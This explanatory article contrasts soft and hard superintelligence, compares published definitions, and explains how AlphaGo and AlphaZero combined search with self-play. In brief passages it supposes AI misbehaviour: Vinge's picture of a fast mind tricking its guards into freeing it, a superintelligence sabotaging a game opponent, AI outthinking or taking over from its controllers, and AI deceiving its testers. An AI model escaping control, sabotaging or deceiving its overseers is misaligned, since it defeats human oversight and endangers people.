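# Soft and hard superintelligence, and what wins in games and mathematics show about general capability

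## What is superintelligence, and why are games and mathematics used to judge progress towards it?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) with abilities well beyond those of humans. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition: an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually every field of interest. This definition doesn't specify which humans, or how many of them working together. People use the word both for AI that slightly outperforms the best individuals in many important fields ("soft" superintelligence) and for AI far more capable than all of humanity combined ("hard" superintelligence).

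Nobody has built hard superintelligence, but AI systems have beaten the world's best players at chess and Go, scored full marks in the leading mathematics contest for school students, and helped to prove one of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. How much we can learn about superintelligence from these wins depends first on the difference between narrow and general ability.

A narrow system does one task, or a few very similar ones. The standard example is playing chess, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses in its glossary. A chess program may beat every human and still be unable to add up a shopping bill. A general-purpose system handles many kinds of task. Anthropic's Claude, for example, can summarise a contract, fix a computer program and attempt a proof. How many kinds of task a system can handle is separate from how well it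 does them, so a general-purpose system can be mediocre at everything.

The line between narrow and general systems is not always clear. AlphaFold is a program from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that predicts the shapes of proteins. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) do not count AlphaFold or the Go program AlphaGo as a superintelligence, because each is superhuman in only one domain. Yet Bengio and colleagues list a later version, AlphaFold 3, among general-purpose systems, because scientists can adapt such models to a variety of molecular problems. Generality is a matter of degree, and a biologist may draw the line differently from someone worried about superintelligence.

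Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches a typical human on most cognitive tasks, such as writing, planning or programming. Genewein and colleagues use roughly this standard. Bengio and colleagues require AI to equal or surpass human performance on all or almost all such tasks. Current systems are far above human level at some tasks and below it at others, so a system could meet the lower standard and still fall well short of the higher one.

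Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff might last months and a slow one decades. The usual argument for a fast takeoff is that an AI able to do AI research could build a better successor, which would then do the research even better.

### How the systems learn

Apart from Deep Blue, the 1990s chess computer, the systems relevant here rely on neural networks, which are programs built from many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit combines numbers from the layer before and passes on a result. Every connection between units has a strength, called its weight, and training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network makes fewer mistakes. Programmers choose the layout and the training procedure, but they do not write the rules that the finished network follows. Bengio and colleagues explain that in an image-recognition network,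 the early layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something and receives a score, or reward, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In a game, the score can simply be the result. In mathematics, it can come from a program that compares the final answer with a known one or checks a proof. Games and much of mathematics are checkable fields, meaning that a program can easily and reliably decide whether an answer is right or who has won. A great deal of other work, such as writing a condolence letter or a business plan, usually needs a person to judge which version is better, and human judgement is slow to collect and open to dispute.

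A language model is a neural network trained first to predict text and then to answer, reason and act. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes it in one sentence as a machine that predicts the next token, which is roughly a word. Some words break into several tokens, so "unbelievable" might become "un", "believ" and "able". To write an answer, the model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text so far, and repeats.

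Developers first pre-train a model on billions or trillions of examples. Bengio and colleagues say this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training, which often includes reinforcement learning, then turns the text predictor into a system that follows instructions and works through a problem in steps before answering. The first chatbots responded to a prompt and then stopped. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI safety* that their successors browse the web, run code and carry out complex projects.

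Google attributed AlphaGo's success to deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) combined with reinforcement learning. The language models behind modern chatbots rely on both as well. The large difference is that a language model is trained on text about almost every subject, while AlphaGo was trained only on Go.

### Why researchers chose games, and then mathematics

Shannon (1950) made the classic case for chess in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*. He conceded that the problem was "perhaps of no practical importance" but gave four reasons to start with it. First, the rules define exactly which moves are legal, and checkmate is an exact goal. Second, the problem is hard but not hopeless. Third, the separate squares and pieces suit a digital computer. Fourth, people generally believe that skilful chess requires thinking, so a machine that played well would force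 them to either accept that machines might think or narrow what they mean by "thinking".

Shannon calculated that a machine could not play chess by examining every possible game. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side leads to roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game in which each side makes 40 moves leads to about 10<sup>120</sup>. A machine that examined one line of play every microsecond would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move. A chess machine therefore needs some way of judging a position without playing it out to the end. Nim, a game of taking matches from piles, is far simpler. A short calculation in binary arithmetic reveals which player can force a win, and a machine could already play it perfectly by 1950, so beating people at Nim is very little evidence of general capability.

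Chess also has a clear ranking of human players against which programs could be measured. Most other human skills, such as management, lack one this clear. IBM's company history *Deep Blue* reports that chess programs won several amateur tournaments in the 1970s but remained far below grandmaster strength, and that a later machine, Deep Thought, became the first to defeat a grandmaster. In February 1996, Deep Blue took a game from the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but lost the match 4–2. It won the rematch the following year, examining 200 million positions a second.

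After chess, Go was the obvious next target. Google DeepMind puts the number of possible Go board configurations at 10<sup>170</sup>, compared with Shannon's rough figure of 10<sup>43</sup> positions for chess. Just before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, called Go the "outstanding grand challenge" for AI. As a co-founder of DeepMind, Hassabis was not a neutral judge of its importance, but AlphaGo's win did come a decade earlier than many people had predicted.

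The International Mathematical Olympiad is convenient in most of the same ways. It has run annually since 1959 (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). Each country sends six pre-university students to attempt six very difficult problems worth 42 points in total, and about 8% of contestants win gold. The problems are new each year, which helps guard against data contamination, where test questions appear in a model's training data and inflate its scores. As a further precaution in 2026, companies received the problems only after the human contestants had sat the exam, and had to submit solutions within a time limit (The Standard, *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*).

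The comparison with humans is weaker in the Mathematical Olympiad than in chess or Go. Kasparov and Lee were among the greatest players in history, but Olympiad contestants are under 20, and most of the world's strongest mathematicians do not compete. A gold medal ranks a system among the best school-age problem solvers but does not by itself rank it against professionals.

Open research problems remove that limitation. No examiner has the answer in advance, and the human competitors are everyone who has tried to solve the problem. Solutions are judged by their proofs, particularly formal proofs, which are written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof ran to 17 million lines,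 too many for any referee to read in a reasonable time. But within about a day, according to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checking programs had accepted the proof. Two separate tools also confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly the Riemann hypothesis. This last check is needed because a valid formal proof can establish something weaker than its author intended, a failure that Levine uses to illustrate how a proving tool can go wrong.

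Games and mathematics are good yardsticks because they have clear rules and reliable verdicts. Most intellectual work has neither, which makes them unusual samples of it. A chess computer, for example, never has to work out what game it is playing. Bengio and colleagues describe a broader "evaluation gap", in which test results often overstate how useful a system will be in practice because tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks.

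### Milestones from 1997 to 2026

IBM, Google and The Standard report the contest results below, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records the proof.

- May 1997: Deep Blue, a specialised chess computer, beats Garry Kasparov 3.5–2.5.
- March 2016: AlphaGo, a specialised Go program, beats Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, 4–1.
- July 2024: specialised Google systems solve four of the six olympiad problems, a silver-medal score.
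- July 2025: general models from Google and OpenAI reach gold-medal scores at the olympiad.
- July 2026: AI models from Huawei and Xiaohongshu get full marks, as do seven of 666 human contestants.
- November 2026: Alpöge releases a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude.

Deep Blue could only play chess, and it went to the Smithsonian museum after its match. But engineers can apply the methods behind such a machine to other problems. Shannon had hoped that solving chess would act as a "wedge" for greater problems, including translation and logical deduction, and IBM credits Deep Blue's design with later uses in finance and drug research. In 2016, Google similarly hoped to apply AlphaGo's techniques elsewhere, but said that AI was still "a long way" from the full range of human intellectual tasks.

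By contrast, the Google and OpenAI models that won gold in 2025 were general-purpose "reasoning" models, according to *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025), a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune. Claude is also a general language model, though the Riemann proof came from a mathematician working with it.

Two questions remain. Does a specialised system's win show anything beyond skill at that one task, perhaps about the method behind it? And is a general model's win evidence of general ability, or only of one more area of great strength in a jagged profile of abilities?

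## How do soft and hard superintelligence differ?

Neither "soft superintelligence" nor "hard superintelligence" has an agreed definition. "Hard superintelligence" appears in online debates about AI risk, often without explanation. In one debate, a reader had to ask what the writer meant by it, and guessed an intellect vastly greater than all of humanity's combined. "Soft superintelligence" is even vaguer and mostly refers to whatever falls short of the hard kind. The best-known definitions of superintelligence don't use the words "soft" or "hard".

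Under the working definitions used here, soft superintelligence outperforms the best individual humans in many important fields, but its abilities are uneven and fall short of what humanity can do together. Hard superintelligence far exceeds humanity's combined effort in virtually every field. The gap between them is wide enough that an AI could outperform any single university, and so be well beyond soft superintelligence, without matching the world's scientists as a whole.

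### Faster minds and better minds

In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good compared the machine with one person at a time, so a machine could meet this very high standard and still lose to a thousand clever people working together.

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted Good's definition and then distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence while discussing whether people could safely confine a superhuman AI. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, asked readers to imagine being prisoners whose guards think a million times more slowly than they do. One week for the guards would be about 19,000 years for the prisoners, who would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Vinge called this faster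 thinking "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would be more than a human-level mind running faster. Vinge admitted that it was hard to say what it would be like, but asked whether a dog's mind, sped up enough to live through a thousand years, would ever arrive at a single human idea.

The analogy is convincing for dogs but applies less clearly to humans, because a thousand years of human thought has produced ideas that nobody alive at the start could have had. A single human-level mind running fast enough might do the same on its own. Vinge also allowed that cleverly rewiring the dog mind might change the outcome, and a fast human-level AI could try to rewire itself.

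Vinge's terms "weak" and "strong" superhumanity describe the kind of mind, so they are not the same as soft and hard superintelligence, despite the similar names. A million human-level AIs, each thinking a million times faster than a person, would count as weak in Vinge's sense but might still outproduce every research institution on Earth.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Speed superintelligence* defines the first as a system with the abilities of an ordinary human mind that works far more quickly. Vinge called this weak superhumanity. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and the companion entry *Collective superintelligence* requires that its overall performance vastly exceed that of any existing cognitive system across many very general fields. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual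 work that humans in practice can't do at all, just as humans can do things other animals can't.

Companies and research fields already work as collective intelligences. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* concludes that they are superintelligent only in a limited sense, since Bostrom reserves the term for systems much more powerful than current human groups. Adding people to a group also helps less when they can't easily divide the work. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, considers the task of finding a fact on the internet. One person working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, but ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit quicker than one.

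Speed, collective and quality superintelligence describe how a system is better than us, but not by how much. Bostrom's term "strong superintelligence" does describe the amount, and it is the closest established match for hard superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, describes a growth curve in which machine intelligence passes human level, later passes the point where one AI system is as capable as all of human civilisation, and only after that becomes strong superintelligence. Bostrom's plain "superintelligence", which readers usually take to mean better than the best individual, is not quite the same as soft superintelligence, because it requires a large lead in virtually every field, while soft superintelligence requires a lead only in many.

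### Grading one field at a time

Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, starts from a single field and grades performance within it:

- Subhuman: worse than most humans.
- Par-human: about as good as most humans, better in some places and worse in others.
- Weakly superhuman: better than everyone most of the time, and better than most people all of the time.
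- Strongly superhuman: better than all humans by a significant margin.
- Optimal: impossible to improve on.

AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol fits "weakly superhuman", since the best human players could still win a game. The optimal grade exists because some fields have a ceiling. A machine that plays Nim perfectly can't get any better, and no amount of intelligence will beat a careful opponent at noughts and crosses, though Arbital adds that a superintelligence intent on winning a real game might sabotage the other player. On this account, a superintelligence is strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive field.

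Arbital presents superintelligence as the same concept as Good's ultraintelligent machine, but its definition is stricter. Good required the machine to surpass any one person, while Arbital requires a superintelligence's estimates to be at least as good as those of every human *and every human group*. Such a system might not know how many hydrogen atoms there are in the Sun. But no person or group should be able to predict that its estimate will be 10% too low because hydrogen atoms are light, since the system would have already considered that.

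### Google DeepMind's bar

Genewein and colleagues, who all list Google DeepMind as an affiliation, reserve the term "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) for a system that outperforms large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. AlphaGo and AlphaFold are far too narrow to meet this definition.

A proposed contest makes the bar concrete. Tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spend ten years on a single problem, which is roughly the effort of an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. The AI must reliably do better in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. With 20,000 experts, it would have to beat 200,000 expert-years of work within about a year. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because with unlimited tools they could build an ASI, hand it the problem and claim a draw.

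They also considered calling an AI superintelligent once adding a large group of humans to it made virtually no difference to the results. They rejected this "human obsolescence" test because it could set a much higher bar and invites a misunderstanding. Even if people had nothing to add to the thinking, someone would still have to use the system to produce things that people find worthwhile.

There is a wide range of capability between AGI and ASI. Genewein and colleagues accept that a system at human-expert level across a broad set of tasks, but no higher, would arguably also be a form of superintelligence, though they don't name it. Soft superintelligence falls somewhere in this range, but its abilities are more uneven than those of an all-round expert.

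Behind the informal bar is a formal measure, the Legg–Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over every task that a computer could in principle simulate. The standard formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is a task, V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect on that task, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. Each extra bit halves a task's weight, so simple tasks count for more. Nobody can compute K in general, so nobody can give real systems an exact score. Genewein and colleagues use the formula to support the looser point that intelligence lies on a continuum and that exactly where the AGI and ASI lines fall doesn't matter much. Because the score is an average, two systems with the same score might have quite different strengths, and Genewein and colleagues expect real systems to be jagged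 compared with humans.

### Narrow and general columns

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) deals with unevenness by separating depth from breadth. The rows of its "Levels of AGI" grid run from "Emerging", about as good as an unskilled human, through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, to "Superhuman", better than all humans. The two columns are for narrow and general systems.

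In the narrow column, Deep Blue and AlphaGo are at the 99th-percentile level. AlphaFold, Stockfish (a chess program) and AlphaZero (AlphaGo's more general successor) are at the top level. In the general column, ChatGPT and its rivals were at the lowest level, "Emerging", in 2023, and every level above was empty, including the top one, which Morris and colleagues label artificial superintelligence.

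A general system is rated at a given level only if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on a few. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the leading language models "competent" at short essays but only "emerging" at mathematics. A large improvement in mathematics would not by itself have raised those models' general rating.

The grid's percentiles stop at 100, so a program that barely beats the world champion gets the same level as one that never loses. The percentiles also rank individual adults, so the grid has no level for beating an organisation. Morris and colleagues describe their placements as approximate because no standard set of tasks existed for making them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) treats the grid as a first step but still notes a lack of empirical grounding.

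Other writers use the same words for different levels of ability. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines "full" AGI as AI that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above top expert level, which no single human can do, only large collections of top experts. It reserves "superintelligence" for AI that outperforms humanity's collective expertise, though many people would already call full AGI superintelligent. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* sets a lower bar, using the word with a qualifier for AI that modestly exceeds human ability across almost all economically meaningful tasks. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that a superintelligence could set its own goals. This is separate from ability, since a highly capable system might pursue only the goals that people give it.

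Some writers on AI risk prefer to distinguish "moderate" from "overwhelming" superintelligence. The moderate kind is smarter than any individual, but people might still control it. The overwhelming kind is so far ahead of humanity that it could outthink any attempt at control. One objection is that whether an AI can overwhelm people also depends on their defenses. A fairly modest AI might take over a world with poor computer security, while a stronger one might fail in a world that had prepared for it. People who like the term reply that they want to avoid being overwhelmed, however it happens. That is a fair reason to care about the outcome, but "overwhelming" then describes an AI and its surroundings together, so the label could change even if the AI didn't.

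### Three measures

Goals and defences aside, most of these definitions differ in margin, breadth and comparison group. Margin is how far the AI exceeds human performance. Breadth is the range of fields in which it does so. The comparison group is who it has to beat, whether one person, a large organisation or all of humanity.

| Definition | Margin | Breadth | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
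| Good's ultraintelligent machine | Far ahead | All intellectual activities | Any one person |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | Far ahead | Virtually every field | The best individual |
| Second Thoughts: intermediate superintelligence | Modest | Almost all economically meaningful tasks | Humans, number unspecified |
| Morris and colleagues: artificial superintelligence | Any | Most cognitive tasks | Every individual |
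| Genewein and colleagues: ASI | Reliably better and about ten times faster | Virtually all tasks | Tens of thousands of experts |
| Keep the Future Human: superintelligence | Far ahead | All domains | Collective human expertise |
| Soft superintelligence | Any | Many important fields | The best individuals |
| Hard superintelligence | Far ahead | Virtually every field | All of humanity |

The margin by which computers beat humans has no common unit across fields. Second Thoughts compares multiplication, where computers beat us by an astronomical factor, with chess, where the best program wins nearly every time but the gap is more like that between an assault rifle and a musket. Judging whether a system is "far ahead" in every field at once can therefore only be rough.

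The difference between soft and hard superintelligence almost disappears in board games but is very large in engineering. A thousand chess grandmasters working together would probably not play much better than the strongest of them, so a program that easily beats the world champion has more or less beaten humanity. Designing an airliner, however, takes thousands of people with different skills, and a machine slightly better than the best aircraft engineer would still be nowhere near doing the whole job. This is one reason to be careful about what a victory over a champion shows.

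### Five systems compared

| System | Margin | Breadth | Largest human group it beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator app | Enormous | Arithmetic | All of humanity |
| AlphaZero | Large | Chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) | Every individual, and probably any team without computers |
| AlphaFold | Large | Predicting protein shapes | All unaided human predictors, but not laboratories |
| Leading language model, late 2026 | From far above to below human level | Very wide | Varies by task |
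| Hard superintelligence (hypothetical) | Very large | Virtually every field | All of humanity |

The calculator is at the top of the table because it can multiply faster than all of humanity combined. If all eight billion people on Earth each did one long multiplication a minute, they would finish about 130 million a second, while an ordinary phone can do billions. The calculator matches a hard superintelligence on margin and comparison group, and falls short only on breadth. Morris and colleagues don't count calculator software as AI at all.

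AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, is a little broader, since the same method mastered three games. It is still a narrow superhuman system because it cannot do unrelated tasks, such as explaining a contract.

AlphaFold is harder to classify because its classification depends on what equipment the humans have. Without equipment, people can't predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence nearly as accurately as AlphaFold. But laboratories can determine shapes by experiment, and scientists use the results to check AlphaFold's predictions. Genewein and colleagues faced the same difficulty when choosing which year's technology their experts would have.

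A late-2026 language model doesn't fit neatly into one category. It is much broader than AlphaFold, but it is better than humans at some tasks and worse at others. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* describes current models as excelling at reading, writing and mathematics and doing poorly at long-term memory. On the Riemann hypothesis, Claude helped to do what every earlier mathematician had failed to do, but Alpöge worked with it, so the comparison is between mathematicians without Claude and one mathematician with it. The human obsolescence test concerns how far Claude would have got alone.

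Whether such a model counts as a soft superintelligence depends on how many fields "many" means and whether wins achieved with human help count. Genewein and colleagues judge current models to be superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough" for AGI, let alone ASI. Someone who cares mainly about mathematics could reasonably say that soft superintelligence has arrived, while someone who wants an AI to run a hospital could reasonably disagree. Nobody could make a similar case for hard superintelligence, because a system that does worse than skilled humans at ordinary tasks fails the breadth requirement, so there is no need to compare it with humanity as a whole.

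### Level is separate from speed

Soft and hard are levels of ability, while fast and slow describe how quickly AI gets from one level to another. People often confuse the two distinctions and assume that a hard superintelligence would have to appear suddenly.

Bostrom's equation for the growth of machine intelligence helps to keep them apart. As *Superintelligence 6* gives it:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

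Optimisation power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The equation gives the rate at which the system's intelligence is growing at any moment. The level it eventually reaches depends on how long that growth continues, so even slow growth can reach any level if it lasts long enough.

Suppose, for illustration, that there were an agreed scale on which hard superintelligence was a thousand times as capable as soft. An AI that doubled in capability every month would go from soft to hard in about ten months, while one that improved by 15% a year would need about fifty years. Slower growth would give governments and researchers decades to react, but the resulting system would be just as powerful.

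The opposite combination, a fast takeoff that stops at soft superintelligence, is also possible. AI might surpass the best individuals in a few months and then stall, perhaps because further progress needed slow laboratory experiments or more computer chips than anyone could make. Second Thoughts, written when GPT-4 was still a recent model, expected a messy intermediate period of years, if not decades, that might never end in an explosion. Some of its evidence is now out of date, such as the claim that AI could only write small programs and couldn't handle novel problems. But a long intermediate period remains possible even with much better AI programmers, since training a new model still takes time and hardware.

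The terms for speed are as unsettled as the terms for level. In Bostrom's scheme, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Many people would call a six-month takeoff fast, but Bostrom would call it moderate. A speed superintelligence is a mind that thinks quickly, though it could take a century of research to build.

### Do the weaker uses dilute the word?

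Looser use of the term "superintelligence" is spreading. Noahpinion, an economics blog, cites AI's recent mathematical results as a sign that humans have invented "machines that are smarter than we are", though it acknowledges that their abilities are uneven.

Some people in AI safety want to keep "superintelligence" for systems that are better than humans at practically everything. They point out that this was the original meaning, and that hardly anyone called Deep Blue a superintelligence for winning at chess. They also suspect marketing, since a company whose model is superb at programming but unreliable elsewhere has an obvious motive to call it superintelligent. If the public gets used to products called superintelligent that do no great harm, warnings about hard superintelligence may start to sound silly.

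Others think that trying to preserve the old meaning will fail and isn't desirable anyway. People now need a name for systems that are somewhat general and somewhat superhuman. If most researchers end up studying weaker kinds of superintelligence, anyone who insists on the old meaning will have to keep interrupting conversations to argue about vocabulary. It would be easier to give the extreme case its own name, one so clumsy that nobody will want to use it for anything else. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, took a similar approach when it adopted "transformative AI" for AI powerful enough to radically change society.

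The second group is probably right about how people will talk, since nobody can enforce a definition. The first group is right that the ambiguity does damage. A reader who hears that a superintelligence has proved the Riemann hypothesis may assume that everything written about hard superintelligence now applies to Claude. Another may notice that Claude hasn't taken over the world and decide that the warnings were nonsense. Arbital's advice is more useful than either position. Anyone describing a problem associated with superintelligence should name the particular ability that causes it, such as being able to deceive the people who test the system, because many of these problems should appear well before superintelligence does.

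## How did self-play and search surpass human players at Go and chess?

DeepMind's Go and chess programs combined search, which looks ahead through possible moves before choosing one, with self-play, in which a program learns from games against copies of itself. Chess programs had used search for decades, and self-play had already produced a superhuman backgammon program. Between 2015 and 2018, DeepMind built a series of programs in which search and self-play improved each other, with less and less human help.

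### Why Deep Blue's method did not work for Go

Deep Blue searched very fast and judged positions by rules that people had written. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who helped to build it, credit its win over Kasparov to several things, including a chip designed for chess search, a database of grandmaster games and a complex evaluation function, which gives each position a score. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how this works in Stockfish, a later chess program with a very similar design. The 2016 version of Stockfish gives a weight to each of a set of features chosen by experts, such as the pieces each side has left, the pawn structure and the safety of the kings, and adds up the results. The search, called alpha–beta search, assumes that both players will pick the moves that score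 best for them, and it saves time by skipping lines that can't affect the choice of move. For example, once it finds a reply that wins the queen for nothing, it doesn't need to look at the opponent's other replies, because the original move is already bad.

Go is much harder to search than chess. A typical position has about 35 legal moves in chess and 250 in Go, according to *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016). Looking four moves ahead, two by each side, therefore means considering about 1.5 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go.

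Evaluation was an even bigger obstacle, because nobody had written a good evaluation function for Go. Counting the pieces gives a rough idea of who is winning at chess, but Go stones are all alike, and the value of each depends on the stones around it and sometimes on others across the board.

The best Go programs before AlphaGo got around this with Monte Carlo tree search. In its original form, this method judges a position by playing many quick, partly random games from it to the end and counting the wins. It then spends more time on the moves that have done well. These programs reached strong amateur level.

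### AlphaGo learned from people first

AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and added two neural networks to guide it. The policy network gives each legal move a probability, so the search can concentrate on a few promising moves out of 250. The value network estimates who will win from a position, which reduces the need to play each line to the end.

Silver and colleagues first trained the policy network to predict the moves of strong amateurs, using about 30 million positions from an online Go server. It predicted the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier program. This first stage took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs). The network then played against earlier versions of itself for a day, and training made it more likely to choose the moves the winning side had played. Afterwards it won more than 80% of its games against the version trained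 only on human moves.

The first value network, trained on whole human games, memorised their results and did badly on new positions, because successive positions in a game differ by a single stone but share the same result. The team fixed this by generating 30 million self-play games and taking only one position from each.

During a match, AlphaGo judged each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one fast game played to the end. The version that used this average won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one of the two. The policy network trained to imitate humans guided the search better than the stronger network trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest this is probably because people consider a variety of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on a single best one.

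In October 2015, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. It was the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. Fan Hui won two of five faster, informal games, which both sides had agreed beforehand would not count. The match version ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, but it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

Fan Hui was a 2-dan professional, on a scale that goes up to 9 dan. Five months after playing him, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1. For that match, DeepMind used larger networks and 48 TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks. It also trained the value network on games that AlphaGo had played using its full search, and repeated this several times. This was an early step towards the method of AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero.

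### The training loop of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero started with random weights and used no human games. DeepMind (2017) argued that human knowledge can be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues add that imitating experts may limit how good a program can become. They replaced AlphaGo's two networks with a single network that has two outputs. They also dropped the fast games played to the end, though the search is still called "Monte Carlo" after the random games it once used. AlphaZero later used almost the same method for chess, shogi and Go.

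The network takes the current position, s, and produces a list of probabilities, p, with one entry for each possible move. It also produces a number, v, which predicts the result on a scale from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to +1 (a certain win). At the start of training both outputs are meaningless, because the weights are random.

The search then improves on this initial guess by running simulations, 1,600 per move in AlphaGo Zero's training and 800 in AlphaZero's. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows one line of play. At every position along the way, it picks the move a with the highest score:

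Score = Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ<sub>b</sub> N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

- Q(s,a) is the average value, so far, of the positions that the search has reached through move a.
- P(s,a) is the probability that the network gave to move a in position s.
- N(s,a) is the number of visits to move a, meaning how many simulations have tried it from s.
- Σ<sub>b</sub> N(s,b) is the total number of visits to all the moves b available from s.
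- c is a constant that sets how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely tried.

Q is higher for moves that have turned out well. The rest of the formula adds a bonus for moves with a high probability and few visits.

Suppose that c = 1 and the search has made 100 visits from the current position, all to two moves. Move A has an average value of 0.55, a probability of 0.4 and 80 visits. Move B has an average value of 0.50, a probability of 0.6 and 20 visits. The square root of 100 is 10, so the scores are:

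A: 0.55 + 0.4 × 10 / 81 ≈ 0.60

B: 0.50 + 0.6 × 10 / 21 ≈ 0.79

The next simulation tries B, even though A has the better average. After only twenty visits, B may be stronger than it looks. If B's average stayed at 0.50, its bonus would shrink with each visit, and A would take the lead again after 46 more visits.

Eventually a simulation reaches a position new to the search. The network evaluates it once, and the search uses that value to update the average value of every move that led there, counting what is good for one player as bad for the other. If the game has ended at that position, the search uses the actual result instead of the network's estimate.

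After the last simulation, the program turns the visit counts into probabilities, π. Each move's share is proportional to N(s,a)<sup>1/τ</sup>, where τ, the "temperature", controls how much variety there is. With τ = 1, the shares match the visits. If the search above had stopped at 100 visits, π would be 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, so the search would have reversed the network's original preference for B by 0.6 to 0.4.

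For the first 30 moves of a training game, AlphaGo Zero picks each move at random according to the search probabilities π, which keeps the games varied. After that, it plays the move the search visited most. It also adds random noise to the network's probabilities before each search, so that the search sometimes tries moves with low network probabilities.

The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends. The rules then give the result, z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Every position in the game now has two targets for the network to match: the search's probabilities π and the final result z. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the following "loss", a measure of error:

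l = (z − v)² − π<sup>T</sup> log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² measures how wrong the predicted result was. If the network predicted 0.5, the term is 0.25 if the player won and 2.25 if the player lost.

The term −π<sup>T</sup> log p measures how far the network's probabilities are from the search's. For each move, it multiplies the search's probability by the logarithm of the network's, then adds up the results and reverses the sign. The superscript T is notation for this multiplying and adding. In the example with moves A and B, the term is about 0.84. It would fall to its minimum, 0.50, if the network's probabilities matched the search's exactly.

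In the last term, θ stands for all the network's weights, and ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares. The constant c, which is 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero, is unrelated to the c in the selection rule. The last term discourages large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games.

The updated network then guides the search in the next round of games. The search usually finds much stronger moves than the network would pick alone, so the network can keep improving by learning to copy them. As it improves, the search starts from a better guess and becomes stronger too. Training on the final results keeps the process aimed at winning. If the network overrates a type of position, the program will keep losing from it, and those losses will lower v.

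### What AlphaGo Zero gained from dropping human games

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, and people soon cited this speed in arguments about takeoff. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100–0 under the time limits of the Lee match. AlphaGo Zero used 4 TPUs, while the earlier version used 48.

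DeepMind then trained a larger AlphaGo Zero network for 40 days on 29 million games. This version won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017.

The ratings that Silver and colleagues published complicate the idea that human knowledge had been holding the program back, which the 100–0 score seems to support. They use the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means about a 75% chance of winning.

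| Program | Trained on human games? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | No | 5,185 |

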